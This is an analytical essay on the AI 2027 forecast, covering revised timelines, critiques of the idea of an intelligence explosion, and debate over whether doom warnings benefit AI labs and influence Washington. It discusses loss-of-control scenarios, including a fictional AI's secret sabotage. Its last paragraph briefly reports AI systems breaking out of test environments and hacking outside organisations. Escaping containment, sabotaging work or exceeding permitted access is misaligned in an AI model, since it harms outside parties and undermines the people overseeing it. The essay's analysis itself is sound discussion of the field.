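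A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point a company would prefer an all-AI staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

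Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so they concluded that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. The fictional OpenBrain reaches that level five months later. Their own model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

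The estimate is quite uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were, it got figures from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. The public version also omits the evidence behind METR's judgement that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Two of the authors' additional methods extrapolate from what Anthropic and its employees report about their own productivity, so the company's optimism could still affect the forecast.

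The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the authors' worries about AI, thinks they moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in a different way in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the day of the November update. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute twelve days after AI 2027 appeared, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.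 Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, which fits their view.

Kapoor and colleagues also complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. This is close to a charge of criti-hype, but their objection is that both groups exaggerate how fast society will change.

AI 2027 is partly protected from this criticism because its crucial events happen inside one company, OpenBrain. When Anton Leicht, another critic, argued that society would slow AI down, the authors replied that most of the development in their story happens before the public widely adopts the new systems. Hospitals and law firms could be slow to change without delaying OpenBrain's research.

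Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about automated research are therefore more damaging. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The index behind METR's estimate consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so scores could rise twice as fast without research ability doing the same. AI research may suffer less from this problem than other fields do, because researchers can often measure whether a change has improved a model, though someone still has to choose which changes are worth trying.

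### The intelligence explosion and loss of control

The record so far comes from a period when people still directed AI research, but the authors' most dramatic claims concern what happens afterwards. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week. That is a speed-up of roughly 50 times, compared with the 1.7 times that METR implied for Anthropic. The authors estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it.

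Steve Newman objected that a single bottleneck could limit the speedup. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best researchers at everything, it no longer has to wait for people on any task. Greenblatt conceded that it might still have to wait for chips to run experiments on. He thought better judgement about which experiments to run could perhaps make the same chips more than 100 times as productive, but he based this on extrapolating the difference between typical and excellent human researchers far beyond the human range. Nobody has data on researchers that capable, and accurate revenue forecasts don't provide any.

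The loss-of-control story has been tested even less. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project noted that much of what the scenario says about training AI to be honest and harmless was already true in April 2025, and so was easy to predict. AI 2027 also forecast that chatbots would no longer misbehave as wildly as they had in 2023 and 2024 unless users encouraged them. The project listed a possible counterexample: in 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it. If this counts as a miss, the forecast was too optimistic about AI companies' control of their products. But a chatbot insulting people in public is very different from Agent-4's secret sabotage.

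## Whether such warnings help the labs

A forecaster can be sincere, and even correct, and still help the AI companies. In his 2026 essay, Marcus argues that people who announce the imminent arrival of general AI have sped AI up. Most of them want to slow it down, at least until somebody can make it safe.

### The own-goal argument

According to Marcus, people who seemed independent of the AI companies, and who had influence in Washington, declared that language models would soon change the world. This was "essentially free publicity" for the companies, which grew rich on a promise of general AI that they had not kept. He says it also led the White House to believe that the models were critical to the nation's survival. In his account, officials then wanted the technology badly enough to seize it, and governments began using unreliable software in war, where a mistake could escalate a conflict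 and kill thousands or even millions of people.

He gives the most support to his premise that the forecasters exaggerated. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he listed tasks that language models did badly, such as telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He thought it absurd to expect models to master them all within two or three years. Parts of the list are now outdated because models have since become much better at mathematics and programming.

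Marcus asserts a link between publicity and wealth but gives no figures on press coverage, investment or company valuations. The labs' rapidly growing revenue is an obvious rival explanation, since it would have attracted investors without any predictions of doom.

Marcus has one case for the link to government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the military use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then turned to OpenAI and got Sam Altman to sign what Marcus considers a weak contract full of loopholes. The episode shows that Hegseth wanted the technology, but not why. Marcus says only "perhaps in part because of the hype", and the line about whetting Hegseth's appetite comes from Casey Mock, another writer, whom Marcus quotes. Hegseth may have thought the models were useful,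 or have believed what the companies told him.

The essay also never mentions AI 2027. It criticizes everyone who says general AI is near, and its opening example is a tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark. Kokotajlo and his co-authors belong to that group, but the essay offers no way to tell how much of the supposed damage they did.

### How Washington read the scenario

AI 2027 reached Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", referring to Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on the show. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if America paused, China would carry on and Americans would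 end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Gyges treats this answer as proof that the warning misfired. Gyges thinks people broadly took AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China rather than unsafe AI, and blames the storytelling. An arms race with a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while the American one can still turn out well. A reader could easily conclude that safety means America winning. Gyges describes the emphasis fairly, but the plot supports the opposite conclusion. In the race ending, the Americans keep going because China is close behind, and almost everyone dies.

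Another reader replied to Gyges that American policymakers had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so Vance would have had this worry anyway. This reader thought it a considerable achievement that the vice president did not reject a pause outright. Gyges answered that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will never choose the pause. The interview can't settle this disagreement, because nobody had asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario.

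In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare about an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks the group's work inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Ngo would rather challenge the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo said "maybe he's right about that", which is probably as close as the authors have come to accepting the own-goal argument. He explained that they had written about the race because policymakers were already thinking in those terms, and they wanted to show them a way out of it. The labs benefit if the government believes it is in a race, because it then has a reason not to hold them back, though Ngo's objection isn't about their profits.

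### Saying it openly

Some of the scenario's defenders accept that a warning can have side effects but think people should give it anyway. In an online argument about the title, one defender wrote that anyone who expects AI this soon should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can correct them if they are wrong and treat the problem with the urgency it deserves if they are right. The other person was uneasy about the title and felt that it somehow went along with hype, "using it, or adding to it, or something". At least one author now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

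The defence gives the authors a good reason to publish what they believe, but it doesn't show that the labs gain nothing. It is also weaker in practice, because corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a later 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that millions of people read AI 2027. Far fewer probably followed the blog posts in which the authors moved their dates back and then forward again. Officials can also believe that AI will be immensely powerful but ignore the advice to slow down.

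### Evidence on hype and investment

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* contains the most careful examination of the supposed effect on investment. It reconstructs the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and one premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had made a similar claim and added that the talk fuels a race between nations.

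Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. The paper finds "no evidence" that the talk caused the rise and proposes a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investors and also gave people more reason to worry. It adds that even if the warnings did bring in money, some of it could go towards dealing with AI's current problems.

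ChatGPT is a convincing explanation for most of the increase, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the warnings. The paper measures nothing itself, so "no evidence" here means only that nobody has shown an effect, not that a search for one failed. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the conclusion that warnings do no harm.

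The paper has slightly more evidence on distraction. It cites a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown while fear of extinction spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding. This counts against Marcus's complaint that "unrealistic melodrama" draws attention away from cybercrime and deepfakes, but it provides little evidence about whether such warnings also enriched the labs.

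No published study appears to have measured the effect of AI 2027 on investors, the public or lawmakers. Researchers usually measure an announcement's effect on investors by looking for a jump in share prices, but that would not have worked here. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in April 2025, and the scenario came out the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which sent the stock market down. An experiment would be easier. Researchers could give the scenario to some investors or congressional staff and not to others, then ask both groups how much they would invest in AI companies and how strictly they would regulate them. Until someone does this, claims that AI 2027 helped the labs or helped the cause of safety are guesses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "helped advance the discourse".

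### If doom sells, why don't all the labs sell it?

Defenders of AI warnings often argue that if frightening people were good marketing, more AI companies would have done it. OpenAI and Anthropic talk about catastrophe, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek mostly don't, and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed "doomers". The timing is also odd for a marketing strategy, since Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very hopeful essay about life with advanced AI, in 2024, when Anthropic was raising money.

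History gives some support to this argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. It also argues that a company that deliberately spread fear would risk more regulation, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want it. OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff fit the same pattern, because a company that profited from alarm would have had less reason to stop employees from raising it.

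But companies can have different interests. Meta was letting anyone download its models, and calling them a threat to humanity would have invited a ban on the practice. Its silence therefore doesn't show that warnings were useless to Anthropic, which kept its models under its own control and presented itself as the careful company. More importantly, the argument concerns what the labs say about themselves, while Marcus claims that they profit from what outsiders say. A company could stay cheerful in public and still benefit when a former employee tells the vice president that its technology will decide the future of the world.

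The same distinction applies to the complaint about "doom trolling" that the computer scientist Newport made in *Dear AI Companies* (2026). He asks readers to imagine that Ford published a glossy report warning that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and said it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in *When AI builds itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders.

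A company might reply that it believes the warning, but that if it stopped, somebody worse would take the lead. Newport clearly regards this as an excuse. Whether or not the dilemma holds for companies, it doesn't apply to the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI and has no research to stop. Its members believe the danger is real and try to persuade governments to slow the labs down, which is roughly what Newport says an honest believer should do.

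### What Plan A would cost the labs

The authors' strongest reply to the suggestion that they serve the industry is Plan A, their July 2026 proposal for a slowdown deal between the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Under the plan, superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would.

The plan would take away most of what makes a leading lab valuable. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could read a lab's training code, see its results and run the same experiments as its researchers. A staff member at METR, writing in *total research transparency would be nice*, likes the idea but says it would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP".

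All new training would happen in data centres with American and Chinese inspectors, and probably inspectors from other countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. The new data centres would have kill switches that either government could use if the deal collapsed. For anyone who distrusts the switches, Kokotajlo described to Lawfare a "very dumb" alternative in which America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each side can easily seize the other's.

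Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would go on training and selling AI, but the two governments would cap its abilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s the cap would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts until researchers had worked out how to make anything smarter safe. It also predicts that the economy would grow extraordinarily fast in the meantime, so the labs would have plenty of customers. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI would become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for buyers.

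One provision does favour the existing companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, says that it bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves and which compete with the labs' paid products. The critique's main objections are that governments could read almost everything people do with AI and that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two powers. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban. The author also said that the group had tried hard to prevent a concentration of power, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans were at least as bad in this respect as anything critics feared.

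Plan A is weak evidence about what the authors' warnings have done, because it would burden the labs only if governments adopted it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Any free publicity from AI 2027 came in 2025 and needed no one's consent. The group also lists smaller measures that Congress could pass sooner, including whistleblower protection and a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. That rule would limit the labs' research directly, without a treaty.

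Events since July have complicated the idea that the labs want to be left alone. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. In September, the opinion column *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) described the leaders of the frontier labs as calling on Washington to regulate the industry and slow it down.

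*Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that JD Vance asked why AI companies wanted the government to regulate them, and that he wanted rules that would address the risks while keeping America ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called the companies' campaign for regulation a "Trojan horse". Two weeks later, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

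Marcus would have predicted part of this. An administration whose vice president had read AI 2027 took superintelligence seriously and still declined to slow its development. But it also refused the labs the regulation they had asked for, so if their requests were sincere, this was not a simple victory for their lobbying. AI 2027's influence is even harder to isolate, because by September 2026 AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and officials no longer needed a forecast to know that the technology was powerful.
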